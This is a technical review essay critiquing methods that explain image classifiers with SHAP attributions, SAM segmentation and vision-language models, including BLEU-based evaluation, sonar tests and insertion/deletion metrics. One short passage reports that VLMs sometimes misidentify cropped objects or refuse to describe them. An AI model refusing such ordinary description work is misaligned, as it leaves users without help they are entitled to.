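To choose a prompt, Natarajan and Nambiar compared LLaVA's replies with a reference, which was a person's description of the eagle photo. They measured the similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed it as a cheap way to compare machine translations with human ones. The formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

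Here p₁ is the share of words in the new text that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A word or sequence counts only as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the new text is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c and r are the lengths of the new text and the reference in words.

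Suppose the reference is "a white head and tail and a brown body". The text "a white head and a brown body" is correct but two words shorter. All its words and word pairs match the reference, as do 4 of its 5 three-word sequences and 2 of its 4 four-word sequences. The brevity penalty is 0.75, so the score is 0.60. The text "a white head and tail and a black body" has the wrong body colour but scores 0.75. A good paraphrase that shares no four-word sequence with the reference would score 0.

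LLaVA's scores for the eagle were:

| Prompt | BLEU |
|---|---|
| "Explain?" | 0.1171 |
| Explain the object, no label | 0.1627 |
| Explain the object, "bird" | 0.1293 |
| Explain the object, "eagle" | 0.2627 |
| Explain the object, "bald_eagle" | 0.2668 |

Natarajan and Nambiar put the label in the prompt because they conclude that the classifier's prediction "directly influences" the VLM's. The label clearly steers the text, but the rise from 0.1627 to 0.2668 shows how LLaVA responds to the label, not how DenseNet121 works. Anyone who recognised the bird could have typed "bald eagle" into the prompt and got the same improvement without a classifier. The reference uses the word "eagle" four times and never uses "bird", and a reply to a prompt containing "eagle" will probably repeat the word and so match phrases like "the eagle's head". This may also be why "bird", though correct, did worse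 than no label.

The classifier affects LLaVA's input only through the label and the peak point, which SAM uses to make the cut-out. Suppose one classifier identifies eagles by their white heads and another by the shape of their wings. If both label the photo "bald eagle" and SAM returns the whole bird for both peak points, LLaVA gets identical inputs. The two texts can then differ only by chance, even though the classifiers had different reasons. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) raise a similar objection in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, that VLMs are designed for general visual understanding, not for the reasoning of a particular classifier.

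None of the prompts named the wrong species, so the test doesn't show what happens when the classifier is wrong. Other experiments suggest that the text would often agree with the wrong label. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten VLMs questions about pictures and added a false description to the prompt, with a warning that the text might contain errors. On everyday photos, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later model in the LLaVA family, fell from 79% to 29%. The accuracy of a version about five times as large fell from 83% to 43%. Claude Sonnet was the most robust of the ten, with 67% accuracy without the false text and 68% with it. A whole false description probably misleads a model more than a one-word label does, and these models are now old, so the effect in a current pipeline could be much smaller.

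The BLEU scores are also weak evidence, although 0.27 isn't a low score. In the original BLEU experiments, a human translator scored 0.26 against two references. Papineni and colleagues note that BLEU needs to agree with human judges only on average over a test corpus, and that scores for individual sentences often differ from human judgment. Natarajan and Nambiar had one reference for one eagle photo, and they chose the prompt using the same scores they report as results.

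Comparisons between VLMs are hard to interpret too. GIT, another VLM in the test, scored 0.0000 on nearly every prompt. Because of the brevity penalty, even a ten-word extract from the reference, which has about 80 words, would score less than 0.001, so GIT's zeros may mean only that its captions were short.

### Sonar images

Natarajan and Nambiar also applied VALE to sonar images, which are made from underwater sound echoes. They gathered 753 images of ships, 123 of planes and 578 of the seafloor from public collections, and added flipped, cropped and rotated copies to balance the classes. They then added new layers to DenseNet121 and trained it on these images. It reached 96% accuracy on the test images. If they made the copies before setting the test images aside, copies of the same image could be in both the training and test sets, which would make the 96% too high.

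The classifier missed 11% of the ships, and 10% of the images it labelled "airplane" were something else, presumably mostly ships. An explanation would be most useful for these misclassified images, but the classifier labelled all the sonar examples in the paper correctly.

Because sonar images are often coarse, Natarajan and Nambiar gave SAM the two highest-scoring points instead of one, and they report better masks. According to the *Supplementary material*, when SAM gets more than one point, it returns a single mask from a separate output instead of three to choose from. However, SHAP's partition method can leave many pixels tied for the highest score, so the two points could easily be next to each other, and the second may not add much information.

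The original prompt worked badly on sonar. LLaVA's reply described the plane as apparently made of wood, and Natarajan and Nambiar report that it mistook the ship for a wooden boat or a toy. They wrote a new prompt, which stated that the image came from synthetic aperture sonar and asked for a description of only the object, without the background. The BLEU scores rose for all three classes:

| Image | Original prompt | Sonar prompt |
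|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.0732 | 0.1216 |
| Seafloor | 0.0000 | 0.1954 |
| Ship | 0.0567 | 0.2695 |

The new reply about the plane was more cautious. It mentioned a body, wings and possibly a tail, and said the resolution was too low for details. The new reply about the ship was much more specific and described a yacht with windows and portholes along its sides, although the reply to the original prompt had said the image of the same ship was too pixelated to make out details.

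The portholes may well have come from what LLaVA had learned about ships in training. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports that when a picture contradicts what a VLM learned in training, the model often answers from its training instead, and that blurring the picture makes the model rely on it even less. Sonar images are already blurry, so the label and the prompt probably influence the text more here than they would for a sharp photo.

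A more basic problem with the ship's score is that LLaVA's reply and the reference are probably not independent. They share a run of 17 words about the hull, windows and portholes, and another five words soon after, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The long run alone provides 14 matching four-word sequences, and the score would be much lower without it.

For the seafloor class, it isn't clear what "the object" is. The prompt calls for a description of only the object, not the background, but the image "contains no objects", according to the reference. SAM isn't well suited to this class either, because its developers removed masks that covered more than 90% of an image from the training data. A point on the seafloor is therefore more likely to produce the outline of a rock or a ripple than of the whole floor.

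The classifier may also have chosen "seafloor" because nothing in the image looked like a ship or a plane. In that case, covering any one patch of sand would hardly change the output, and the position of the peak point would be largely arbitrary. The best explanation would be something like "there is no ship or plane here", which a description of one cut-out patch can't establish.

### Missing tests and later versions

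The paper prints only four references, one for the eagle and one for each sonar class. Natarajan and Nambiar attribute the small number to a lack of annotated data and computing power. More references of the same kind would make the scores more reliable, but the scores would still measure how closely the text resembles a person's description of the picture, regardless of what the classifier did. The paper doesn't test faithfulness. It also has no user study, so it offers no evidence for its conclusion that VALE "boosts interpretability and confidence".

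There is also no simple control that gives LLaVA the whole photo and the label, without SHAP or SAM. If the text came out much the same, the SHAP map would be contributing little to it. For the eagle, I expect the main difference would be that the text no longer described the bird as in mid-flight.

The published code may also give different results from the paper. The project's website, *Language-Aware Visual Explanations* (LAVE), uses a new name for the pipeline and lists DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of Deep SHAP, and TinyLLaVA, a VLM with 3.1 billion parameters. The paper used LLaVA, and the run limit it describes suggests the partition method, the SHAP library's default for images. A different SHAP method could move the peak point and so change both the cut-out and the text.

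No one appears to have independently replicated VALE. *Synth-SONAR* (2024), a paper on generating artificial sonar images, cites VALE but doesn't repeat its experiments. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pipeline that combines a VLM with Grad-CAM-style heatmaps. It assesses a classifier on a whole dataset as well as on single images, which could help developers find recurring mistakes. Its stated limitations include dependence on the VLM and on prompt quality, a weakness VALE shares.

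Prabhakaran and colleagues fill in a fixed sentence instead of using a VLM. Their program adds up the SHAP scores for each category of shape, discards the categories that don't support the label, and inserts up to three of the rest into the sentence. One example attributes a prediction to "a large complex structure, a medium rectangular structure, and a small circular structure". If no shape supports the label, the program names the background instead.

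They argue that this keeps the text strictly faithful. It is faithful to the SHAP scores, including any errors in them. Unlike VALE's text, the sentence changes whenever a different category of shape comes first. But "a large complex structure" is much less useful to a bird-watcher than "a white head and tail".

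## Should the image be segmented before or after the scores are computed?

VALE scores the pixels first and segments afterwards. Other methods segment the whole image first and use each segment as a SHAP player, so every score belongs to a region. The two orders can pick out different parts of the image for the same photo and classifier.

### What a peak point can miss

In the waterbird example, the water had a higher Shapley value (0.500) than the bird (0.375), but the peak point can still fall on the bird once the program spreads the scores over pixels. Suppose the bird fills 10% of the photo, the water 60% and the sky 30%. Each 1% of the photo then gets a score of 0.0375 if it shows the bird and 0.0083 if it shows the water. The peak is therefore on the bird, so SAM cuts out the bird and the VLM never receives the water.

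The peak would move to the water only if the water contributed the same 0.500 from less than about 13% of the photo. Water, snow and grass usually fill much more than that, so even a large contribution looks faint. The peak point is better at finding small shortcuts, such as the source tag in the horse photos.

If the bird, the water and the sky are themselves the players, a program can compare their three scores directly, and the water ranks first regardless of its size.

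A pipeline that scores pixels first can recover much of this by adding up the scores inside each mask. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that this sum equals the score the group would get as a single player, provided that the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They add that real models rarely meet these conditions. With a fixed baseline such as grey, only the first condition matters, because the payoff no longer depends on what the hidden parts might contain.

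The sum can differ from the single score because of interactions. According to *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021), interactions between two inputs in different groups cancel out, and only those among three or more inputs remain. For example, the water scores 0.500 as a single player. If it is cut into two halves and either half has the same effect as all the water, the halves' scores add up to 0.467. If the water has an effect only when both halves are visible, they add up to 0.533. The water scores higher than the bird in all three cases, so the sum is good enough for ranking here.

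In practice, coarse maps can also credit the wrong segment. If one of the partition method's unsplit rectangles contains a wing and some water, part of the wing's credit ends up in the water's total.

Another remedy is to keep several masks. After cutting out the bird, a program can find the highest score outside that mask, which would be on the water, and give SAM a second point there.

A pipeline should also show the negative scores. Rashid and colleagues explained a network that detects facial features. For a person with black hair, its output for "brown hair" was below the baseline, and the hair got negative scores. The peak point has the highest score in the image, so it would fall outside the hair, even though the hair is the reason for the answer.

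### Segments as players

*Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for using meaningful regions as players when explaining models that write captions. Programs often divide a photo into a grid of squares and treat the squares as independent, even though neighbouring squares may well show the same object. Cafagna and colleagues instead took the regions from the captioning model's own image-processing layers.

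*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) explains image classifiers in three steps. First, SAM divides the photo into segments, which the paper calls concepts. These segments are the players in the Shapley calculation.

Next, the program builds a small substitute for the classifier, known as a surrogate, because running the real one for every combination of segments would take too long:

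surrogate output = L(h(b))

Here b is a list with a 1 for each visible segment and a 0 for each hidden one. L is the classifier's last layer, with its weights frozen. In ResNet-50, the classifier used in the main tests, this layer turns 2,048 numbers into a score for each class. The new part, h, produces those 2,048 numbers directly from the list. To train h, the program hides random combinations of segments, runs the real classifier on the resulting images, and adjusts h until the surrogate gives similar probabilities. Each photo needs its own surrogate because the third segment might be a wing in one photo and a tree in another.

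Finally, the program estimates the Shapley values by Monte Carlo sampling. For each segment, it draws 50,000 random groups of other segments and averages how much the surrogate's output changes when the segment is added. The explanation shows the set of segments with the highest total score and covers everything else. Taken literally, this definition selects every segment with a positive score, so the explanation again leaves out evidence against the label.

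Sun and colleagues report that the same sampling took more than 24 hours for one image with the real classifier and about four minutes with the surrogate. They conclude that a surrogate is necessary, but they need one largely because they draw so many samples. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with 1,024 combinations on ordinary classifiers in less than a second per photo.

### Insertion and deletion scores

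Researchers usually judge such rankings by insertion, which restores the parts to a covered image from the highest-scored to the lowest, and deletion, which covers the parts of the full image in the same order. After each step, researchers plot the classifier's output for the label. The score is the area under this curve, which equals the average output during the test because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

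In the waterbird photo, the water has the highest Shapley value, followed by the bird and then the sky. During insertion, the output rises from 0.05 to 0.45, 0.90 and then 0.95. During deletion, it falls from 0.95 to 0.35 and then 0.05, where it stays. Putting the bird first changes only one value in each curve, from 0.45 to 0.35 for insertion and from 0.35 to 0.50 for deletion.

The scores also depend on what the horizontal axis measures. If it counts parts, each of the three takes up a third of the axis. If it counts pixels, as in the tests by Rashid and colleagues, the water takes up 60%. With straight lines between the points, the scores are:

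| Order | Insertion, counting parts | Deletion, counting parts | Insertion, counting pixels | Deletion, counting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water, bird, sky | 0.617 | 0.300 | 0.495 | 0.425 |
| bird, water, sky | 0.583 | 0.350 | 0.673 | 0.253 |

The Shapley order wins both tests when they count parts, but loses both when they count pixels. It loses for the same reason that the peak point falls on the bird, which is that the bird contributes a lot for its size. Counting pixels therefore favours methods that find small, concentrated regions. Counting parts favours methods with large parts, because a single step can restore half the photo.

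Sun and colleagues tested Explain Any Concept by restoring and removing whole segments. Its insertion score on ImageNet was 0.834, against 0.766 for LIME, the next best. On COCO, another large collection of photos, it scored 0.834 against LIME's 0.790. The paper's text lists DeepLIFT, the method that Deep SHAP builds on, as the runner-up, but LIME's scores are higher in the paper's table. Explain Any Concept's lead in deletion was much smaller, at 0.238 against 0.253 for DeepLIFT on ImageNet and 0.166 against 0.170 on COCO.

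A separate experiment compared surrogates on ImageNet:

| Surrogate | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the classifier's last layer | 0.818 | 0.125 | about 245 |
| Same design, without the shared layer | 0.504 | 0.329 | about 289 |
| Plain linear model | 0.781 | 0.141 | 31 to 36 |

Sharing the last layer clearly helped, but the plain linear model came fairly close in about a seventh of the time. Both this experiment and the main comparison use ImageNet, but the full method's deletion score here is about half the 0.238 reported there, so it isn't safe to compare numbers between the two.

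Hasić (2025), in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, criticises Explain Any Concept for the amount of computation it needs and for relying on what the paper calls a linear surrogate. Sun and colleagues describe fitting h as "a simple linear neural network learning scheme". If h is linear, h and the last layer together form a linear equation much like LIME's, and the effect of one segment can depend on the others only through the final conversion to probabilities. Such a surrogate may lose most of the interactions between segments, which are the main reason to average over so many groups.

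Hasić's alternative, Any Segment Explanation, runs the real classifier. For each segment, it adds the rise in the output when only that segment is visible to the fall when only that segment is hidden. In the waterbird example, the bird gets 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75, the water 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00 and the sky 0.00 + 0.05 = 0.05. Half of each total in this example is exactly the Shapley value. This holds whenever the parts interact only in pairs, but it can fail when three or more interact jointly. The method needs two runs per segment, plus one for the full photo and one for the baseline.

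On 10,000 ImageNet photos with ResNet-50, Hasić reports scores of 0.911 for insertion and 0.090 for deletion, compared with 0.834 and 0.238 for Explain Any Concept. Hasić's method took 1.6 seconds on average, and Explain Any Concept took 60. Across four classifiers, Explain Any Concept did better in only one of the eight comparisons, deletion on MobileNet-v2, where it scored 0.060 against 0.066.

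These results don't show how much harm the surrogate did, because Any Segment Explanation also uses different segments. It combines masks from SAM and its successor SAM 2, and adds one more segment for everything they leave out. Its ranking rule also gives it an advantage in these tests, since the two quantities it adds are the first steps of an insertion test and a deletion test.

### Nested shapes

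MorphoSHAP, the method by Prabhakaran and colleagues, needs no segmentation model. At each grey level of the image, it collects the connected patches that are darker than that level and those that are at least as bright, then fills any holes in them. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested, so a bird's eye and the head around it can both be players. To limit the number of players, MorphoSHAP drops shapes that overlap by more than half with those it has already chosen. KernelSHAP then scores the remaining shapes, replacing hidden ones with mid-grey.

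To draw the heatmap, the program gives each pixel the full score of every shape that contains it, without dividing by the shape's size, which removes the bias towards small regions. If the bird, the water and the sky were three separate shapes, the water would be the brightest part of the map.

However, nesting can bring the bias back. If the water surrounds the bird, filling the hole makes the bird part of the water shape. A pixel is visible whenever any shape that contains it is visible, so showing the water shape also shows the bird. Suppose the program keeps both shapes and, for simplicity, the sky stays hidden. The output is 0.35 with the bird shape alone and 0.90 with the water shape. The Shapley values are 0.15 for the bird shape and 0.70 for the water shape. The bird's pixels belong to both shapes and get 0.85, so the peak is on the bird again. The water shape would still come first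 in the list of scores, but the list wouldn't show how much of the 0.70 came from the water itself.

Averaged over three classifiers on ImageNet, MorphoSHAP scored 0.876 for insertion and 0.126 for deletion, compared with 0.685 and 0.253 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was far from the best of the other methods, so the table below compares MorphoSHAP with the best one on each test. "Rectangles" means SHAP's partition method, and ShapBPT is the colour-based tree from Rashid and colleagues.

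| Dataset | MorphoSHAP insertion | Best rival | MorphoSHAP deletion | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photos) | 0.876 | 0.847 (rectangles) | 0.126 | 0.144 (integrated gradients) |
| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.876 | 0.843 (rectangles) | 0.116 | 0.074 (ShapBPT) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.885 | 0.683 (rectangles) | 0.116 | 0.197 (integrated gradients) |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 0.889 | 0.907 (ShapBPT) | 0.257 | 0.280 (rectangles) |
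| TissueMNIST (tissue) | 0.820 | 0.552 (rectangles) | 0.144 | 0.139 (ShapBPT) |

ShapBPT did better in deletion on Galaxy10 and TissueMNIST, and in insertion on Waterbirds. The averages also don't show some differences between classifiers. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, integrated gradients had a deletion score of 0.137 and MorphoSHAP had 0.165.

The larger problem is that the test's horizontal axis counts each method's own units, which are shapes for MorphoSHAP. If the top shape out of 20 fills half the photo, MorphoSHAP restores half the photo in the first 5% of the test, whereas a method that ranks pixels restores only 5% of it. This may explain part of MorphoSHAP's large lead on EuroSAT, where fields and other large structures are common. A fairer comparison would count pixels for every method and also report the totals for each region, since counting pixels has its own bias.

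### Gaps, overlaps and outlines

SHAP is simplest to apply when the players cover the image without overlapping. Rashid and colleagues point out that SAM's automatic mode returns overlapping masks with no order showing which is part of which. If one mask covers an eagle and another its head, the method needs a rule for whether hiding the eagle also hides the head. MorphoSHAP keeps the head visible. The permitted overlap also affects the results. When Prabhakaran and colleagues raised their limit from 50% to 90%, insertion improved from 0.875 to 0.902 and deletion from 0.244 to 0.213, but the tests took about two and a half times as long.

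Gaps are more dangerous for anyone looking for shortcuts. MorphoSHAP never covers pixels that lie outside all the shapes. If the water in the example belonged to no shape, the output would start at 0.45 instead of 0.05, and the scores would be 0.45 for the bird and 0.05 for the sky. The water would get no score, even though covering it would cut the output from 0.95 to 0.35. Any Segment Explanation avoids this by treating the leftover pixels as a player of their own.

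A segment can also be too coarse. Explain Any Concept computes its scores once, for the masks that SAM first produced, so it can't recover a detail that SAM missed. ShapBPT instead refines the regions while it scores them. It finds the possible cuts from the colours in the image, then uses the classifier's outputs to choose which ones to make.

Rashid and colleagues tested this on an artificial "classifier" that output the share of an object's pixels that were visible, so they knew the right answer. On 574 photos, the colour-based tree beat the rectangles at each of three limits on the number of runs. However, an eagle's white head and brown body may not join until late in such a tree, while SAM can often outline the whole bird. For future work, the researchers suggest combining the two by painting SAM's masks onto the image from largest to smallest, so that each pixel ends up in only one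 mask, and then merging neighbouring regions into a tree. ShapBPT also divides each region's score by its number of pixels, so the values in its maps still have to be totalled for each region.

Even a perfect mask can reveal what it hides, because covering a bird exactly leaves a bird-shaped patch of grey. Goldshmidt (2025) discusses this problem for VLMs in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*. PixelSHAP treats segments as players to explain a VLM's own answers. It hides combinations of objects, asks the VLM the same question each time, and uses the similarity between the new answer and the original one as the payoff.

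Covering the whole box around an object removes its outline but may also hide its neighbours. Goldshmidt's compromise covers the box except where it contains other objects. With four VLMs, this ranked the right object first 0.5 to 8 percentage points more often than exact masks did. The "right" object was the one GPT-4o had named when it wrote the question, which isn't necessarily the one the VLM used. Still, exact masks could easily give misleading scores with a classifier too. If a grey silhouette is enough to keep the output for "bird" high, the bird's score will be too low.

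### What segments can't express

Hiding a segment removes its colour, texture and shape together. Even if the Northern Flicker's red stripe were its own segment, the segment's score couldn't separate the effect of the colour from that of the shape. That would require changing only the colour and running the classifier again. Goldshmidt leaves colour, texture and shape to future work. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that MorphoSHAP may work less well when a classifier relies mainly on fine textures, such as fur, that don't form clear shapes.

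Relations between objects are also lost. In the waterbird example, the bird alone raises the output by 0.30 and the water alone by 0.40, but together they raise it by 0.85. The extra 0.15 comes from the combination, and SHAP gives half of it to each. The final scores don't show that the two interact. These tests also can't show whether the bird has to be on the water or merely in the same photo, because every segment stays where it is.

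### Cost and newer versions of SAM

The computing time depends mainly on the number of segments and how long each run of the model takes. PixelSHAP took between about 15 and 74 seconds per image, depending mostly on the VLM. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) also explains VLMs' answers to questions about photos. In one photo of a bottle, SAM produced 89 segments, which allow 2⁸⁹ combinations, and the study used only 300 of them.

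The chosen combinations are those with the largest KernelSHAP weights. With 89 segments as players, the first to be included are the 178 combinations in which just one segment is visible or just one is hidden. That leaves room for about 120 of the 7,832 combinations with two visible or two hidden segments, so the estimate contains very little information about interactions between segments.

Skipping combinations that probably don't matter can save time. Hasić describes CorrSHAP, which combines each superpixel only with others that look similar. With ResNet-50, it took about half a second instead of 25, and its insertion and deletion scores were slightly better than those from ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. But it could miss an interaction between parts that look different, such as a bird and the water around it.

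A better segmentation model can also reduce the number of players. Azim and colleagues compared three sources of segments on 50 photos taken by visually impaired people. They measured the overlap (IoU) between the regions that SHAP selected and the regions that people had marked as relevant to the question:

| Source of segments | IoU | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.35 | 288 |
| SAM 2 | 0.37 | 216 |
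| Grounded SAM 2 | 0.45 | 17 |

The results varied widely between photos, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the difference between SAM and SAM 2 means little. Grounded SAM 2 adds a detector that finds objects from a text prompt, and SAM 2 then outlines only those objects. The time savings probably come mostly from having fewer segments, since eight objects allow only 256 combinations. SAM 3, which Meta released in 2025, can outline everything that matches a short phrase without a separate detector.

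Segmenting by text prompt is convenient but can miss shortcuts. If the prompt is "bird", the water never becomes a segment, and nobody would think to type "source tag" before knowing that the tag was there. SAM's automatic mode is slower and produces many unhelpful fragments, but it doesn't require anyone to guess what the classifier might be using.

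## How is a highlighted region turned into words?

A VLM accepts only pictures and text, so a pipeline has to put its SHAP scores into one of those forms before the VLM can describe them. There are five main ways to do this:

| Form | What it keeps | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap drawn over the photo | Where the scores are, and roughly how high | Colours and fine detail under the map |
| Cut-out object | The object's own colours and detail | The surroundings and all the scores |
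| Photo darkened where scores are low | Colours and detail where scores are high | Low-scoring areas, and differences among high scores |
| Outline drawn on the full photo | The object and its surroundings | The scores, and whatever is under the line |
| List of regions with scores | The numbers, including negative ones | What the regions look like, unless the photo comes too |

### Drawing the heatmap

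*LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Vision, OpenAI's VLM at the time, a photo, its saliency map, the classifier's top label and the true label. Following a three-step prompt, the VLM first uses the photo and the map to find the areas of focus, then checks the map against the classifier's label, and finally compares that label with the true one and considers whether the background or another object caused confusion. Because the VLM also gets the plain photo, the map doesn't hide any detail, but the VLM has to work out which part of the photo lies under each colour.

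Nguyen and colleagues tested the texts by comparing them with an expert's and reported a BERTScore of 0.934 for classification. Unlike BLEU, which counts exact matches, BERTScore turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. They focused on the precision version, which averages only over the words the VLM wrote, so leaving out half of the expert's points doesn't lower a text's score.

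The BERTScore of 0.934 is based on only five samples and one expert. Raw BERTScores tend to be high for any two English texts on similar subjects, so 0.934 is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the score against the expert's text about a different photo.

Giving the VLM the true label makes the test much easier. Suppose a classifier labels a husky "wolf". A VLM that gets both labels can tell that the classifier was wrong and guess that snow caused the error, without reading the map. An expert who knows the true label might well write the same thing, so the two texts would agree. Without the true label, the VLM might instead cite the animal's wolf-like ears.

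Using the true labels makes sense for a developer who is checking a classifier on labelled photos, but the LangXAI score doesn't show how well the method would work for someone without them, such as a bird-watcher with a new photo. A better test would leave out the true label. Swapping in the map from another photo would also be useful, because if the text hardly changed, the map was contributing little.

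A VLM has clearly misread a map in at least one case. In *Faithful Attention Explainer*, Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci (2024) gave GPT-4 a photo of a bird and a saliency map that highlighted its belly and breast. GPT-4 replied that people typically focus on the head. This is only one example, and the map came from eye tracking, not a classifier, but reading either kind of map is much the same task. The mistake is also easy to overlook because attribution maps for birds often do highlight the head.

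Rong and colleagues built a system that uses a map's scores as weights on the classifier's internal features, so it doesn't have to read the map as a picture. The weights give the highlighted areas more influence on the choice of each word. For the same bird, the system wrote, "This bird has a white belly and breast."

They also measured how often the system's text named the right part. For each bird photo, they found the part nearest the peak of a Grad-CAM map, checked whether the sentence mentioned it, and compared the wording with people's descriptions of that part. The average score was 39.4 out of 100 when the system used its own weights and 44.3 when it used the Grad-CAM map. Even the higher score is low, and the system has the further drawback of needing human-written sentences for training.

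### Darkening everything else

*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* takes a different approach, because a heatmap drawn over a photo can cover the very features the VLM needs. It leaves the high-scoring areas as they are and fades the rest to black. Each pixel's brightness is multiplied by:

M = 1 / (1 + exp(α(β − v)))

Here v is the pixel's value on the attribution map, scaled from 0 to 1. A pixel with v = β keeps half its brightness, and α sets how sharply the picture changes from dark to visible around β.

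Take α = 15 and β = 0.6. For a pixel with v = 0.8, the exponent is 15 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −3, and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so M is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. The pixel looks almost unchanged. For a pixel with v = 0.4, the exponent is 3 and M is about 0.05, so the pixel is nearly black. The settings make a large difference in between:

| Map value v | M with α = 15, β = 0.6 | M with α = 25, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
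| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.924 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.993 |
| 0.8 | 0.953 | 1.000 |

A pixel halfway up the scale is mostly dark with the first pair of settings and almost fully visible with the second. With either pair, values of 0.8 and 1.0 look nearly the same, so the VLM can't determine which of two visible regions mattered more. Black is also ambiguous, since a pixel can be black because its score is low or because it shows part of a black cat.

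Darkening can also hide a large shortcut, for the same reason that the peak point can miss one. In the waterbird example, if the bird's pixels have a map value of 1, the water's pixels have a value of about 0.22, and both pairs of settings turn the water almost completely black. The VLM would receive a bird on a dark background, much like VALE's cut-out. A program could avoid this by darkening whole regions according to their total scores.

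#### Masked images against heatmaps

The researchers compared the two forms on 200 images, using Grad-CAM maps from two classifiers. The VLM had to describe what the classifier was focusing on and rate that focus from 0 to 5. The researchers then read the texts and rejected any that contained incorrect information, didn't match the predicted object, or gave a rating that didn't fit the description. They also rated the maps themselves and calculated the correlation between their ratings and the VLM's:

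| VLM | Accepted, masked | Accepted, heatmap | Correlation, masked | Correlation, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 75.6% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 79.4% | 54.2% | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Both VLMs wrote more acceptable texts from masked images. The gain was large for Gemini, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly improved. The average correlation between the human raters was 0.71.

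The people who designed the method also judged the texts, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the evaluation. The reported percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 200, so the raters may have left some out.

The two forms also came with different prompts. The heatmap prompt had to explain the colours, and it included the sentence "The model's focus is on the object." The prompt for masked images described the model only as "attempting to focus" on it. A VLM given the heatmap prompt may well report that the focus is on the object even when the map shows otherwise, so some of the gap could come from the prompts and not the pictures. Both VLMs are also old now, and newer ones may interpret heatmaps better.

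The settings clearly affected Gemini's ratings. With α = 25, the correlation was 0.50 at β = 0.4, the pair used in the acceptance test, and 0.63 at β = 0.7. The best result was 0.64, for which the paper's table gives α = 15 and β = 0.6 but its text gives α = 25. Shortening or extending the prompt changed the correlation much less, from 0.50 to 0.52 or 0.53. All three pairs of settings gave a higher correlation than the heatmap's 0.41, but the researchers compared them on the main test's images, so the best pair may do slightly worse on new ones.

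#### The red-dot test

One experiment in the paper checks whether the method can detect a shortcut that the researchers planted. They trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs. Some learned from ordinary photos, and others from a set in which the cat photos had a red dot in the top right corner. For each model, a VLM rated the masked images of 20 training photos. The researchers counted a photo as a problem if the label was wrong or the rating was low.

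On average, 28.7% of the photos (about 6 out of 20) were problems for the normal models, compared with 49.5% (about 10 out of 20) for the red-dot models. The correlation between the share of problems and the type of training had a magnitude of 0.70. Checking accuracy would not have revealed much, since the red-dot models still labelled 97.6% of these photos correctly.

This is encouraging because it tests whether the output changes when the classifier's reasons change. But an average difference of four photos in 20 is too small to judge a single model reliably, especially since the normal models also had problems with more than a quarter of the photos. The photos came from the training set, and the test covered only one small, bright shortcut.

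The test also used the VLM's ratings, not its words. The paper doesn't report whether any of the texts mentioned a red dot, which a user would need to read. A program could perhaps separate the two groups without a VLM by measuring how much of each Grad-CAM map falls outside SAM's outline of the cat.

Another weakness of the rating scale is that it partly measures whether the classifier relies on the parts of the image a person expects. It gives 5 to a map that captures the whole object and 2 to one that captures only a small part. If a classifier correctly recognised bald eagles by their white heads, an accurate map of what it used would therefore get a low rating.

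### Cut-outs, outlines and context

A cut-out like VALE's forces the VLM to describe the chosen object, but the VLM may need the surroundings to recognise it. Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Describe Anything*, report that VLMs sometimes misidentify an object in a cropped or masked image, or even refuse to describe it. They built a VLM for describing one region at a time and trained versions of it on different inputs. Another language model then marked the descriptions, giving points for correct details and for leaving out details that didn't belong to the region:

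| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Full photo | 48.7% |
| Tight crop around the region | 60.1% |
| Crop with some surroundings | 65.4% |
| Full photo and tight crop, one after the other | 42.4% |
| Full photo and crop with surroundings, linked inside the model | 67.3% |

The wider crop can be up to three times the region's width and height. It did clearly better than the tight crop, and adding the full photo improved the result only slightly more. Simply supplying the photo and the crop one after the other gave the worst result. Each version was trained separately on its own inputs, so a ready-made VLM may behave differently, but more pictures won't necessarily help.

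Context also makes the text harder to interpret as an explanation. If the VLM receives the whole waterbird photo and mentions the water, the reader can't tell whether the water had a high score or was simply in the picture. The prompt could ask the VLM to describe the highlighted region and its surroundings in separate sentences.

The model from Lian and colleagues takes a mask as a separate input, so it could use SAM's outline directly, and it doesn't need the object's name. If the description is written without the classifier's label, it can't copy details from that label. If the classifier labels a turtle a "volcano", the text should still describe a turtle, and the mismatch would warn the reader.

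Drawing an outline on the full photo is simpler and works with any VLM. But Lian and colleagues point out that the outline may blend into a busy scene, especially around small objects, and that it makes the photo unlike those the VLM was trained on.

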